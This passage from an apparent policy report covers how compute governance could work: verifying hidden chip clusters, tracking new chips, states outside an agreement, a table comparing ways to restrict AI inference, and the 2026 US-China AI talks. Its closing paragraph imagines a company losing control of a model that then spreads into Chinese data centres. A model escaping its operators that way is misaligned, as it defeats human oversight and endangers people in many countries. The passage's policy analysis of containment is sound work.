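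Undeclared chips are the weakest point in verification. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a satellite-image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed some smaller ones. The paper estimates that 10 megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. If a government is hiding its sites, the paper can't rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

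Such clusters matter less for a limit on inference than for a ban on dangerous training. A single secret site could defeat a ban, but 10,000 H100s are less than 0.1 per cent of the compute operating at the end of 2025. The paper's rough figure for all unaccounted-for chips, about a million, would be around 6 per cent of that compute. A secret site that sold inference would also need customers, who might reveal it.

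New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan does most of the advanced packaging, three companies make the necessary memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Members of an agreement could record each chip as it left the factory and, as a last resort, stop production.

### States that stay outside

A country that refused to join could keep using the chips it had, buy more, and sell inference to customers in member states. The Scher and Al Ramiah proposals would restrict exports of AI chips and chip-making equipment, and Scher's would also keep non-members from using members' cloud services. To limit its sales of inference, members would have to tax or ban purchases by their own residents.

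The Montreal Protocol used a similar approach for chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It banned trade in them with countries that had not joined, and every country eventually joined. But manufacturers had affordable substitutes for most uses, whereas a country that gave up AI inference might have to hire people to do the work.

Heim and colleagues expect AI companies to move to places with weaker oversight if states don't reach an agreement. The effect of an agreement would depend on which states joined. The United States and China together have about 82 per cent of the world's AI compute on their territory. If both halved their inference and other countries could supply a quarter more, the world total would fall by at least 36 per cent, compared with 29 per cent if the United States acted alone.

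By the earlier estimate, an American law covering domestic sites and American operators abroad would reach 82 to 86 per cent without Chinese cooperation. China's participation matters more politically, because Congress is unlikely to restrain American companies while Chinese ones expand. It also matters for the future, because China can make its own chips and could supply countries that stayed outside an agreement.

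### Comparison with action on sites

| Approach | Coverage | Speed once law exists | Main leakage | Harm to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American order to domestic sites | 72% of world AI compute | Hours | Sites abroad | High if power is cut, lower if only AI chips stop |
| American order to the five largest owners | 71% of world AI compute | Hours to days | Other owners | Moderate, since providers can exempt hospitals' accounts |
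| Token tax | Taxed purchases in one country | Months | Self-hosted models and foreign accounts | Higher prices, worst for people with little money |
| Agreement between the United States and China | 82% of world AI compute | Depends on national laws | Non-members and hidden sites | Depends on national rules |

Both the provider order and the agreement still require access to physical sites. Officials who suspect a cloud company of lying about its chips need to enter its buildings, and an agreement depends on inspections. Ansari expects rate limits and off-switches to remain mainly national tools even under an agreement, with governments cooperating on verification and on tracking inference across borders.

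Action on sites is still the best option when officials don't trust the provider or when a model runs on a company's own servers. In most other cases an order to the provider is more precise, because the provider can slow a marketing firm's service without affecting an ambulance service that uses the same chips. A tax is too slow for an emergency, but it is the only option in the table that a country with no data centres could use.

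### The American and Chinese talks in 2026

At the White House in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that in the next stage the governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of the technology. He was speaking ahead of another meeting between the two presidents in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also mentions the direct alert channel. None of this would limit compute, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) says the dialogue includes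 no commitment to slow AI development.

According to the AI Futures Project, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies have signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* expresses doubt about restraint in practice, especially between countries, and only somewhat more hope for domestic regulation.

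The alert channel could still be useful in an emergency. If an American company lost control of a model, a warning could reach Beijing in time for China to slow its own data centres before the model spread there. The channel provides neither the legal power to order this nor a register of sites, so China would already need to have both.
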